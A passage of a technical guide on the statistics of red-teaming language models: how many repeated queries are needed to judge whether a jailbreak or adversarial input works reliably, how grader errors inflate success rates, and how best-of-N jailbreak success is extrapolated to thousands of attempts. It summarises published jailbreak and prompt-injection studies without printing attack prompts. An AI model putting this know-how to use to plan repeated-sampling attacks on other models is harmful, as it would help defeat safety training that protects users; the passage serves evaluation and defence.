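The second stage must use only new results. An input with a $p$ of 0.30 that passes the screen has succeeded in at least 80% of its trials by luck, and including those results would inflate its estimate. The tester also can't call the rejected inputs harmless, because the screen is designed to find stable examples, and five failures are compatible with a $p$ of up to 0.45.

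### What published studies use

Larsen recommends one reply per request at a temperature of 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test combines several temperatures. These numbers come from smaller samples of the 20 replies that Llama 3.1 8B gave to each request. The most common verdict in the smaller sample matched that of all 20 replies for 92.5% of requests with one reply, 95.1% with three and 97.8% with ten. Agreement was bound to rise with sample size, because the samples came from the same 20 replies and would match perfectly once they included all 20.

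A more serious limitation is that the most common verdict can hide an unstable adversarial example. If a model complies with a request 20% of the time and otherwise refuses, "refuse" is the correct majority verdict, and a test with three replies will produce it 90% of the time. But 51% of such tests will show no compliance. Larsen's numbers are reasonable for finding a model's usual behavior but much too small for measuring how often it deviates.

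Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, does the opposite of Larsen and uses fewer repeats as the temperature rises: 100 at a temperature of 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The recommendations conflict because Larsen wants a majority verdict, while Broadwater is looking for occasional failures. Larsen adds replies at high temperatures because majority verdicts are harder to settle there. Broadwater argues that fewer samples are needed to reveal failures when the output is more random.

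That argument holds only for inputs that fail more often as the temperature rises. In Broadwater's first experiment, the average failure rate rose only from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. An input that fails 3% of the time at every temperature would show at least one failure in 95% of the 100-query tests but in only 46% of the 20-query tests. Counting the inputs that ever failed could therefore make the higher temperature look safer. Average failure rates do not have this problem, but a tester who wants to compare individual inputs across temperatures should use the same number of repeats at each.

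Many studies still rely on single runs. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, November 2026), the study with an LLM con artist, ran its main tests once and repeated a small subset three times. Of six combinations of model and task type, the steadiest was one with GPT-5.4, where attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time in every run. In the other five, the standard deviation between runs was 5.8 to 11.5 percentage points. These figures are consistent with only six to ten tasks per combination, in which case one changed verdict would move the rate by 10 points or more.

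He and colleagues expect these fluctuations to average out over the full set of tasks. They largely will, but small differences between models remain uncertain. On the 160 Chinese tasks, the attack success rate was 16.9% for GPT-6 and 18.1% for GPT-5.4, a difference of two tasks. Each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so this single run cannot show which model is more resistant.

The table gives the one-sided 95% bounds for the numbers of repeats that several studies used on at least some of their inputs.

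| Repeats | Used by | Highest p compatible with no successes | Lowest p compatible with only successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | He and colleagues | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | Monteuuis and colleagues; *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | Broadwater, temperature 0.8 | 14% | 86% |
| 50 | Broadwater, temperature 0.5; Chouldechova and colleagues | 5.8% | 94.2% |
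| 100 | Broadwater, temperature 0 | 3.0% | 97.0% |

Of these repeat counts, only 100 is large enough to establish stability at the 0.95 cut-off, and none is large enough to show that $p$ is below 1%. Most of the studies had other aims, and with enough inputs even three repeats of each can give a good average across them. Showing that $p$ is below 0.1% takes 2,995 failures in a row. Direct testing therefore soon becomes impractical for very rare successes, and researchers often extrapolate from smaller samples.

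## Confirming that recorded successes are real

A recorded success may be due to chance, a mistake the model also makes on the clean input, or a grading error. Confidence bounds account for chance in a planned series of queries, but they do not correct for selecting inputs because they succeeded, or for grading errors.

### Retesting without the query that found the success

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 candidate inputs once each. Ten of them have a $p$ of 0.9 and the other 990 have a $p$ of 0.01. On average the ten strong inputs produce 9 successes and the 990 weak ones produce 9.9, so the tester records about 19. If the tester sends those 19 again, the expected share that succeeds is

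$$\frac{10 \times 0.9^2 + 990 \times 0.01^2}{10 \times 0.9 + 990 \times 0.01} = \frac{8.2}{18.9} = 43\%$$

The first pass's 19 or so successes in 1,000 queries give a fair estimate of the average $p$ of all the candidates. But it would be a mistake to report those 19 as inputs that work, because more than half of them almost never work.

An item chosen for its high score on a noisy test will tend to score lower next time, because luck helped it get chosen. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates how large the effect can be when a program keeps only the changes that appear to improve it. In its example, a change makes the program worse by $e$, and the measurement is right on average but has random errors with a standard deviation of $e$. When such a change passes, the measurement overstates its effect by about $1.53e$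 on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about $0.53e$.

A noisy first pass can still be a good way to choose candidates. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, distinguishes error in the winner's estimated value from the loss caused by not choosing the truly best option. In the example above, the tester has cut 1,000 candidates to 19 and kept nine of the ten strong inputs, which is useful. But the 19 candidates' perfect record so far can't be used to estimate $p$.

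As in the two-stage plan, the tester can correct for this by sending each recorded success again and counting only the new queries. If the tester sends four new queries for an input with a $p$ of 0.01, the measured success rate will average 21% with the original query included and 1% without it. For an input with a $p$ of 0.9, the averages are 92% and 90%. Including the original query therefore barely changes the estimate for a strong input but greatly inflates it for a fluke, which the retest is meant to catch.

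A candidate found through a long search still needs a retest, even after a long run of successes. Among 10,000 candidates that each work half the time, about ten will succeed ten times in a row by chance. These will look completely reliable but fail on about half of later queries.

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this check in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*. They used an automated search to find inputs that made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct write a particular harmful sentence word for word. The token probabilities that the API reported changed between identical queries, even at a temperature of 0 with a fixed seed, so the researchers sent each successful input once more. About 90% of the inputs, 519 in all, worked a second time.

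That is far better than 43%, probably because of how the search chose its inputs. It ranked candidates by a score for how likely the model was to write the target sentence. When Hayase and colleagues measured this score 1,000 times for one input, its standard deviation was 0.068, whereas the best and worst candidates the search was holding usually differed by at least 3. Chance therefore had little influence on which candidates survived. The grading was also unusually reliable because a program can check for an exact sentence, so any input that failed the second time did so because the service had returned something else.

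Hayase and colleagues infer that a randomly chosen input from their collection would work about 90% of the time. This is right as an average, but one retest cannot show how evenly the failures are spread across the inputs.

Retesting the successes also cannot recover the inputs that the first pass missed. With a $p$ of 0.9, the first pass missed only one of the ten strong inputs, but with a $p$ of 0.3 it would have missed seven. To find out how many unstable examples a collection contains, a tester must also retest some of the failures.

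### Repeating the clean input as often as the altered one

Retesting only the altered input does not show whether the attack caused the error or the question is hard in any wording, so the clean input needs as many queries as the altered one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend this for comparisons between attacks. They also advise keeping the result for each request, so that readers can see which requests succeed without any attack.

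Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran such a control in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*. In their main experiment, an LLM rewrote mathematics problems without changing their meaning, and the target model tried to solve them. An LLM grader checked that the meaning was unchanged and that the target's answer was wrong. The search allowed up to 15 rewritings per problem and stopped at the target's first failure. It used only problems that the target had solved in their original form, so the rewriting appeared to cause any failure.

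For the control, the researchers asked two of the target models each original question as many times as the search had queried the model. They then reran the rewritten questions that had caused failures, five times each. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and MATH-500, a set of harder ones.

| Target model and questions | Clean question failed at least once | Search found a failure | Failure rate when rerun |
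|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 68.0% | 94.0% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 78.1% | 88.6% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, GSM8K | 39.3% | 61.7% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 42.0% | 62.7% | 53.5% |

In Hou and colleagues' experiments, repeating the clean question produced between 64% and 88% as many failures as the attack did. These results don't support their conclusion that the rewriting, rather than repeated sampling, is the main cause of the failures.

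Even the remaining gap of 11 to 26 points is hard to interpret, because the search stops at its first success and the number of samples given to the clean question is unclear. Hou and colleagues write that they sampled each question "the same number of times" as the search, which could mean the full 15 or the number of queries before the search stopped. Suppose that rewriting has no effect and the model fails 20% of the time on any wording. A search with up to 15 tries will find a failure for 96% of questions. If each clean question gets only as many tries as its search used, the model will fail at least once on only 55% of them, because most searches stopped early. The attack would then appear to beat its control by 41 points despite having no effect. The clean question should also get up to 15 tries, with the same rule for stopping.

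The target also ran at different temperatures: 0 in the main experiment, which produced the search results, and 0.6 in the clean repeats and the reruns. At 0, the model would rarely fail when asked again a question it had already solved, so the figures in the clean column would have been much lower. But each rewriting would still have given the model a new chance to fail, since a harmless change of wording can change the answer when the decision is close, just as random sampling can. A better control for a search at a temperature of 0 would be 15 rewordings written without any feedback from the target.

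The reruns are the stronger evidence. On average, the rewritten questions failed about half the time on new queries, so most of them cannot have been one-in-a-hundred flukes. An input that fails on half of all queries is unstable at best by the definition used here, although Hou and colleagues call the weaknesses reproducible. The averages could also come from a mix of stable examples and flukes. Whether the inputs are adversarial examples at all depends on how often the clean versions of the same questions fail, which five reruns of each original would have measured.

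### How grader errors build up over repeats

The control does not cancel the grader's mistakes, because an attack often changes the style of the replies as well as their content, and a grader may misread one style more often than another. Chouldechova and colleagues show how such mistakes enter a success rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The success rate that a tester can expect to record is

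$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

The same formula applies to one input if $p$ takes the place of $\alpha$. It has an awkward consequence for stable examples. If the grader recognises 90% of real successes, an input that works every time will have a recorded rate of about 90%, so no input will reach a cut-off of 0.95 except by luck. At the other end, an input that never works will seem to succeed as often as the false positive rate. A tester who knows both error rates can solve for the true value:

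$$p = \frac{\text{recorded rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

The grader's overall accuracy is not enough to make this correction. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, with a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The expected recorded success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This could happen if the grader recognised 76% of successes and wrongly flagged 16% of failures on the first system, but recognised 90% and wrongly flagged 30% on the second. The second system would look more vulnerable only because the grader makes different errors on its replies.

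They also cite a real case in which the choice of grader reversed a ranking. One jailbreak had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based grader. With an LLM grader, the same attack had a success rate of 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Repeated queries magnify different grading errors depending on how the tester counts successes. An any-of-$k$ rate needs only one success per input, so each harmless reply is another chance for a false one. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false success among $k$ harmless replies is $1-(1-\text{FPR})^k$, which is 63% for a false positive rate of 1% and 100 replies. An all-of-$k$ rate needs every reply to be graded a success. False successes almost never occur $k$ times in a row, but the input fails if the grader misses a single real success.

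| Counting rule | Input that never works passes (FPR 1%) | Input that always works passes (TPR 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 1% | 95% |
| Any of 10 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| Any of 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| All of 10 | Almost 0% | 60% |
| All of 100 | Almost 0% | 0.6% |

An any-of-$k$ test therefore needs a grader with a low false-positive rate, whereas an all-of-$k$ test needs one with a low false-negative rate, so a grader that works for one may be useless for the other.

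These errors can also occur when marking arithmetic, even though each question has a known answer. Hou and colleagues compared ways of marking replies to the original questions, and a rule that took the last number in a reply as its answer marked 6.6% of correct replies as wrong. In an attack test, each of those replies would count as a successful attack. At that rate, fifteen correct replies would produce at least one false success 64% of the time if the errors were independent. For the attack itself, the researchers used an LLM grader, and human reviewers confirmed 98% of a sample of 150 successes it recorded.

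The weak point in all these calculations is the assumption that grading errors are independent. A grader that misclassifies one odd reply will probably misclassify similar ones. If an altered input makes the model produce the same kind of nonsense every time, and the grader marks it as compliance, the input will pass an all-of-ten test even though its true $p$ is zero. A retest and a comparison with the clean input will also wrongly confirm the success.

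### One set of requests under several graders

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of grader matters when a tester counts the best of many replies. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times, without any jailbreak and at their inference software's default temperature of 0.8. They then applied three graders. The first counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrases from a list of refusals. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was an LLM, Qwen3-30B, which scored whether a reply refused and how specific and convincing it was.

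| Grader | Requests with at least one success in 100 replies |
|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal check by hand | About 42% |

With one reply per request, all three automatic graders gave a success rate of zero. The rise to 100% under the phrase rule shows only that every request got at least one reply without a listed phrase. Some of those replies were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. A rule that wrongly counted 5% of harmless replies as successes would report a success for over 99% of requests after 100 tries each.

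The hand check suggests that much of the remaining rise is real. About 21 of the 50 requests got a harmful answer at least once by the hand count, compared with 25 according to Qwen3-30B. This evidence is weak, because one author judged the replies by personal impression, without written criteria or a second reader. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how many of the extra successes are harmful answers and how many are incoherent text wrongly graded as harmful.

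The phrase rule did even worse on an attack that translated requests into languages with little training data. Across three models, it counted 144 of 150 cases as successes, while Qwen3-30B counted four. The researchers read the 50 replies that their selection program had picked from one of the models, and 31 only translated the request back into English. This attack ranked first of eight under the phrase rule and last under Qwen3-30B.

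A classifier can also miss real successes. For an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, the trained classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while Qwen3-30B found 56. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the two may define success differently, and without human labels nobody can say how many of the 56 were real successes that the classifier missed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides such labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four widely used graders did only slightly better than guessing on average. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one grader scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack.

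The result is narrower than the title suggests. The researchers labelled only replies that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful, since labelling thousands of plain refusals would have wasted their budget. The result therefore leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to grade correctly. It shows that once one grader has flagged a reply, a verdict from another adds very little, not that graders are wrong about half of all replies. Taking a vote among graders does not solve this, because for some requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

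These errors can change how attacks rank. One of the five attacks sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request and was recorded as successful if any reply was flagged. In one comparison it had the highest recorded success rate, but the lowest after *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged replies that human readers also found harmful.

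The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged replies are real successes and the errors are independent, a single flagged reply has a 30% chance of being a real success, and five have an 83% chance of including at least one. Similar replies to the same request often share the same error, so the true gain is likely to be smaller.

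### Ten verdicts on the same reply

A grader can also give conflicting verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues studied this using two versions of Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or harmful. Under their Consistency for Attack Success rule, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the grader's temperature to 0. For the worst-affected attack, the ten-verdict success rate was 86% at a grader temperature of 0 and 32% at 1.0.

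The flat result at a temperature of 0 means the ten verdicts were almost certainly on a single reply. The target model was still sampling at random, so if it had written a new reply for each verdict, some prompts would have failed at least once even with a perfectly consistent grader. The drop is therefore evidence about the grader and is not evidence of how reliably the prompts work on the target. A prompt with a $p$ of 0.1 could pass all ten verdicts if the one reply being graded was plainly harmful.

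Requiring ten verdicts to agree can make the measured success rate less accurate, although Monteuuis and colleagues regard it as a correction to an inflated single-verdict rate. In their example, a grader always flags seven of ten replies and flags each of the other three half the time. The average success rate is 85% with one verdict per reply and almost exactly 70% with ten. If a careful reader would call the three borderline replies harmless, 70% is correct. If the reader would call them harmful, the true rate is 100%, and using ten verdicts doubles the error from 15 to 30 percentage points.

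Setting the grader's temperature to 0 makes it repeat the same verdict on each borderline reply, whether that verdict is right or wrong. This is worth doing because it removes one source of variation from the estimate of $p$, but the tester must still measure the grader's accuracy separately.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. The main text describes a test set of ten prompts, with five searches for each. With ten prompts, one changed verdict on a prompt moves a rate by 10 points. With fifty results, a rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and more if results for the same prompt tend to agree. An appendix instead calculates the margins for 1,000 prompts, which would make them about one point. The direction of the change does not depend on these margins, because a reply cannot pass ten verdicts without passing the first.

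When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten successes in a row while building attacks, the prompts that passed had success rates 12 to 30 percentage points higher on the later ten-verdict test than prompts accepted after one success. This fits the winner's curse, since some prompts succeed once by chance. But the later test also used repeated verdicts on one reply, so the filter may have selected prompts whose replies are easy to grade as well as prompts that work more often.

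### Measuring a grader's errors

Graders can agree with one another and still be wrong, so a tester needs human labels, both for replies the grader flagged and for those it didn't. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged replies, which gives the grader's precision but cannot reveal the successes it missed.

Suppose a grader flags 200 of 10,000 replies as successes. Human reviewers read all 200 and find that 120 are real successes. They also read 300 of the other 9,800, chosen at random, and find three successes. At that rate, the grader has missed about 98, so the true total is about 218. The recorded success rate of 2.0% is close to the estimated true rate of 2.2%, so a tester who compared only the totals would approve the grader. Yet 80 of the flagged replies are false positives, and the grader has found only about 55% of the real successes. Three successes are too few for a precise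 estimate, so the tester should label more of the unflagged replies before relying on the 55% figure.

The reviewers need a written definition of success before they start. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B to rate how specific and convincing a reply was. Someone testing whether safety training holds could reasonably choose the first definition, but finding out whether an attacker gets useful help would require checking that the information is right.

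Reviewers should also not know whether a reply came from a clean or an altered input, because they may expect an attack to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting errors separately by attack or type of harm when there are enough labels. They also warn that a grader's test results do not carry over when a different model applies the same written criteria, a change they made themselves.

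For some attacks, a tester can avoid most of this work by choosing a failure that a program can verify. In a test of indirect prompt injection, for example, a program can check the agent's action log to see whether it sent the email. Where the failure is a matter of judgement, it is best to read at least one flagged reply in full before paying for a retest. If the reply is just a translation of the request, another 59 queries with the same grader will only produce more false successes.

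## Estimating success rates for larger numbers of queries

An attacker may send an input 1,000 times when the tester sent it only 100 times. Estimating the chance that at least one of the 1,000 queries succeeds requires assumptions about queries that nobody has sent. Estimating the rate for fewer than 100 queries requires far weaker assumptions, because the tester can calculate it from the recorded verdicts.

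### Rates for fewer queries than the test used

Suppose an input succeeds once in ten repeats, and the tester wants the chance of at least one success in five queries. Five results drawn at random from the ten will include the success half the time, so the estimate is 50%. With $c$ successes in $n$ repeats, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ results. Of these, $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures and $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only successes, which gives

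$$\text{any-of-}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{all-of-}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Inserting the measured rate of 0.1 into $1-(1-p)^5$ gives 41%, which is correct only if $p$ is exactly 0.1, and ten repeats cannot establish that. On average, this shortcut gives any-of-five rates that are too low. The any-of-five rate rises steeply at low values of $p$ and then flattens, so underestimating $p$ lowers the answer by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. If $p$ is 0.1, the shortcut averages 35% over many tests of ten repeats, while the counting formula averages the true 41%. For all-of-$k$ rates, the shortcut is too high on average. With nine successes in ten and $k=5$, it gives 59%, while the counting formula gives 50%.

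The any-of-$k$ formula comes from tests of programs written by LLMs. *PythonSaga* (2024), a set of Python problems for such tests, traces the measure, called pass@k, to work by Kulal and colleagues in 2019. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ programs passes every test. Generating only $k$ programs per problem gave very noisy results, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) proposed generating a larger number $n$ and using the counting formula. The paper also showed that the shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. Because the counting formula is right on average for any $n$ of at least $k$, it allows a fair comparison between models with different numbers of samples. *PythonSaga* cites a study that drew 200 programs per problem from open models but only 20 from commercial APIs.

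An estimate can be right on average but inaccurate for a single input. After one success in ten queries, the formula puts the any-of-ten rate at 100%, although an input with a $p$ of 0.1 has only a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten queries. After ten failures, it gives 0% for every $k$. These errors average out over a large collection of inputs, so the formula works best for collections, or for single inputs when $n$ is much larger than $k$. It cannot be used when $k$ is larger than $n$.

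### Why the average success rate misleads

To estimate success rates for more queries than were run, a tester needs to know how $p$ varies between inputs. The Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, is a common way to describe this variation. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. In a Beta(1, 9) distribution, the mean is 0.1, but about 9% of inputs have a $p$ below 0.01 and about 4% have a $p$ above 0.3.

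The first query to a random input from this distribution fails with probability 9/10. The inputs that fail tend to be the weaker ones, so their average $p$ is lower, at 1/11, and the second query fails with probability 10/11. The third fails with probability 11/12, and so on. Most of the terms cancel when multiplied:

$$\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{10}{11}\times\frac{11}{12}\times\dots\times\frac{8+k}{9+k}=\frac{9}{9+k}$$

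The any-of-$k$ rate is therefore $1-9/(9+k)$, or 53% at 10 queries and 92% at 100. A tester who used only the average of 0.1 would predict 65% and 99.997%. About one input in 12 will have no successes in 100 queries, whereas the tester would expect about one in 38,000.

For other values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the share of inputs with no success after $k$ queries is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}\;\approx\;\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

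where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the approximation is for large $k$. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the share shrinks. If $\alpha$ is 1, doubling the number of queries halves it. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, halving it takes 32 times as many queries.

The three collections below all have a one-query rate of 10%.

| Distribution of p | Inputs with p below 0.001 | Any of 10 | Any of 100 | Any of 1,000 | Queries for a 95% rate |
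|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input at 0.1 | 0% | 65% | 99.997% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.9% | 53% | 92% | 99% | 171 |
| Beta(0.2, 1.8) | 29% | 34% | 57% | 73% | About 4.6 million |

The differences come from inputs with a very small $p$. After 1,000 queries, any input with a $p$ of 0.01 or more has almost certainly succeeded. The rate could then be 73% or 99%, depending on how many inputs have a $p$ of around 0.001 or less. These inputs contribute almost nothing to the average, and most of them never succeed in a test with 100 repeats.

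### Fitting the distribution

A tester could calculate each input's success rate and fit a Beta curve to the results, but this would treat noisy measurements as exact. An input with a $p$ of 0.02 shows a rate of zero in 82% of tests with ten repeats. The better method works from the counts. If input $i$ succeeded $c_i$ times in $n_i$ repeats, the probability of all the observed counts together is

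$$\prod_i \binom{n_i}{c_i}\,\frac{B(c_i+\alpha,\; n_i-c_i+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, available in any statistics package. A computer searches for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make this product largest. The inputs do not all need the same number of repeats.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, recommend a further step. Instead of relying on the fitted curve for the whole prediction, they start from the any-of-$n$ rate that the tester has already measured and use only $\alpha$ to extend it:

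$$1-\text{any-of-}k \;\approx\; (1-\text{any-of-}n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 20% of inputs have never succeeded after 100 queries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the formula predicts that 8% will still have no success after 1,000. The method suits large collections of inputs. In simulations with 159 inputs, querying each input 50 times gave almost as good estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as querying it 1,000 times, whereas adding more inputs kept improving the fit. With a budget of 10,000 queries, querying 1,000 inputs about ten times each gave the most precise estimate of $\alpha$, though ten queries are far too few to classify any one input as stable.

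### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To test the method, Feng and colleagues combined three jailbreak methods, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two graders into 12 set-ups. In each set-up, they attempted each of 159 harmful requests 10,000 times. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request, predicted how often at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed, and compared this prediction with the rate from the full data. They repeated the draw five times.

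The new method's predictions missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. The usual shortcut, which inserts each request's measured rate into $1-(1-p)^{1000}$ and averages the results, missed by 12.04 points. It is less accurate because it predicts a success rate of zero for any request with no success in 100 attempts, however large $k$ becomes. In one set-up, the true rate was 92.6%, the shortcut predicted 77.2%, and the new method predicted 89.4%.

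The new method's predictions were still too low in 9 of the 12 set-ups, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The Beta curve did not pass a test of fit in three set-ups, where either the test result was borderline or too many requests had success rates close to 0 or 1. Feng and colleagues point out that the method stayed competitive in these three. Its errors were 0.5 and 2.3 points in two of them, but 6.05 points in the third, the largest error of all.

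The experiment also shows that the ranking of jailbreak methods can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one method had a higher success rate than another after one query but a lower rate by the fifteenth. The reversal follows from the fitted curves, in which the first method has a mean of about 27% and an $\alpha$ of 0.16, and the second has a mean of about 15% and an $\alpha$ of 0.37. After 1,000 attempts, the first had succeeded on 75% of requests and the second on 93%.

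Feng and colleagues also used the formula in reverse to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of requests. Using data from 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts for three set-ups where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions are good, but they extrapolate to at most about two and a half times the number of attempts in the data.

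Two features of the design limit what can be inferred from these errors about repeating a single input. First, each attempt could use a new adversarial wording as well as draw a new reply, so $p$ in this study describes a request and an attack method together. The same mathematics applies to identical queries, but the distribution of $p$ may differ. Second, the method predicts recorded successes, including false positives, which accumulate over many attempts. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of at least one recorded success in 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one grader and 88.0% with the other, a gap far larger than the average prediction error.

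### Power laws from repeated sampling

The slow approach to 100% also appears in data that nobody chose to fit a Beta curve. Two teams had found in 2024 that the success rate over many attempts followed a power law. One had small language models solve mathematics problems, and the other tried to jailbreak commercial models. In both cases

$$-\log(\text{any-of-}k)\approx a\,k^{-b}$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. Once most inputs have succeeded, the left side is close to the share that have not.

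Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this looks inconsistent with the formula for a single input. The chance that one input fails on all $k$ attempts is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially and therefore much faster than any power of $k$. They reanalysed the results for 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, with up to 10,000 attempts at each, and confirmed that the failure rate for each problem or request followed the exponential curve.

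Only the average follows a power law. At any given $k$, the inputs that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with a $p$ of about $1/k$ or less, and if a collection has enough of them, some will continue to succeed as $k$ grows. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if the density of $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, and that, under mild conditions, no other shape near zero produces a power law. A Beta distribution has this shape with $b=\alpha$. The density away from zero affects only the early part of the rise.

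For the jailbreaks, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini. When few requests have yet to succeed, halving their number would therefore take about 15 times as many attempts against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 4 times as many against GPT-4o mini. Llama 3 8B was an exception because its success rate rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the 10,000 attempts, so there was no group of requests with a tiny $p$ to slow the rise.

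Schaeffer and colleagues also compared two ways of estimating $b$. The standard method fits a straight line to the measured any-of-$k$ rates on logarithmic axes. Their method fits a distribution to the counts, as above. On simulated data with a known exponent, its relative error was about a tenth as large. On the real data, a standard curve that allows any $p$ up to 1 fitted badly because even the most successful input in most of the collections had a low $p$, such as 0.01 or 0.1, so they had to add a parameter for the maximum $p$. A tester should plot the fitted curve against the measured rates before using it, since a poor fit at the highest values of $p$ can distort the estimate near zero.

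The original team collected the jailbreak data in batches of 60 attempts and stopped at the first success for each request, a flaw the mathematics data did not share. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore concede that calling these "independent attempts" is not fully correct, and they suspect that this is why the two estimates of $b$ agreed less closely for jailbreaks.

### Forecasting across many different queries

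A service with many users also receives a growing variety of inputs. Repeating an input doesn't change its $p$, but each new input may have a higher $p$ than any the tester has seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the largest $p$ among tens of thousands of queries using a test of at most 1,000.

Jones and colleagues took the ten largest values of $p$ in the test and transformed each one to $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the largest transformed values should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted that line and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

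For the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used token probabilities to calculate the probability $p$ that each of four Claude models would give one specific harmful answer, without sampling any replies. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the largest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

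The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter more here because they would falsely reassure a developer.

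Requiring one specific answer is a strict criterion, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that counted any reply containing a key term for the substance. They drew 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts of the largest $p$ were off by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 0.5. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a stronger input probably exists, but not to classify that input as stable or unstable.

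They also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when each query is sent once, and found that it can be high even if no single query has a high $p$. For example, if 100,000 different queries each have a $p$ of 0.00005, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%.

### Expected numbers of failures

The expected number of failures is easier to predict, because it is the one-query rate multiplied by the number of queries, however much the inputs differ. Broadwater uses this formula in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. The main experiment sent 90 prompts from 18 risk categories to four models, 100 times each at temperature 0. A shorter test, with three replies per prompt, had given two of the models similar safety scores, 0.978 for Gemma 3N E4B and 0.989 for GPT-OSS-20B. With 100 replies per prompt, their average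 failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%, or about 19,500 and 7,800 expected failures per 100,000 queries.

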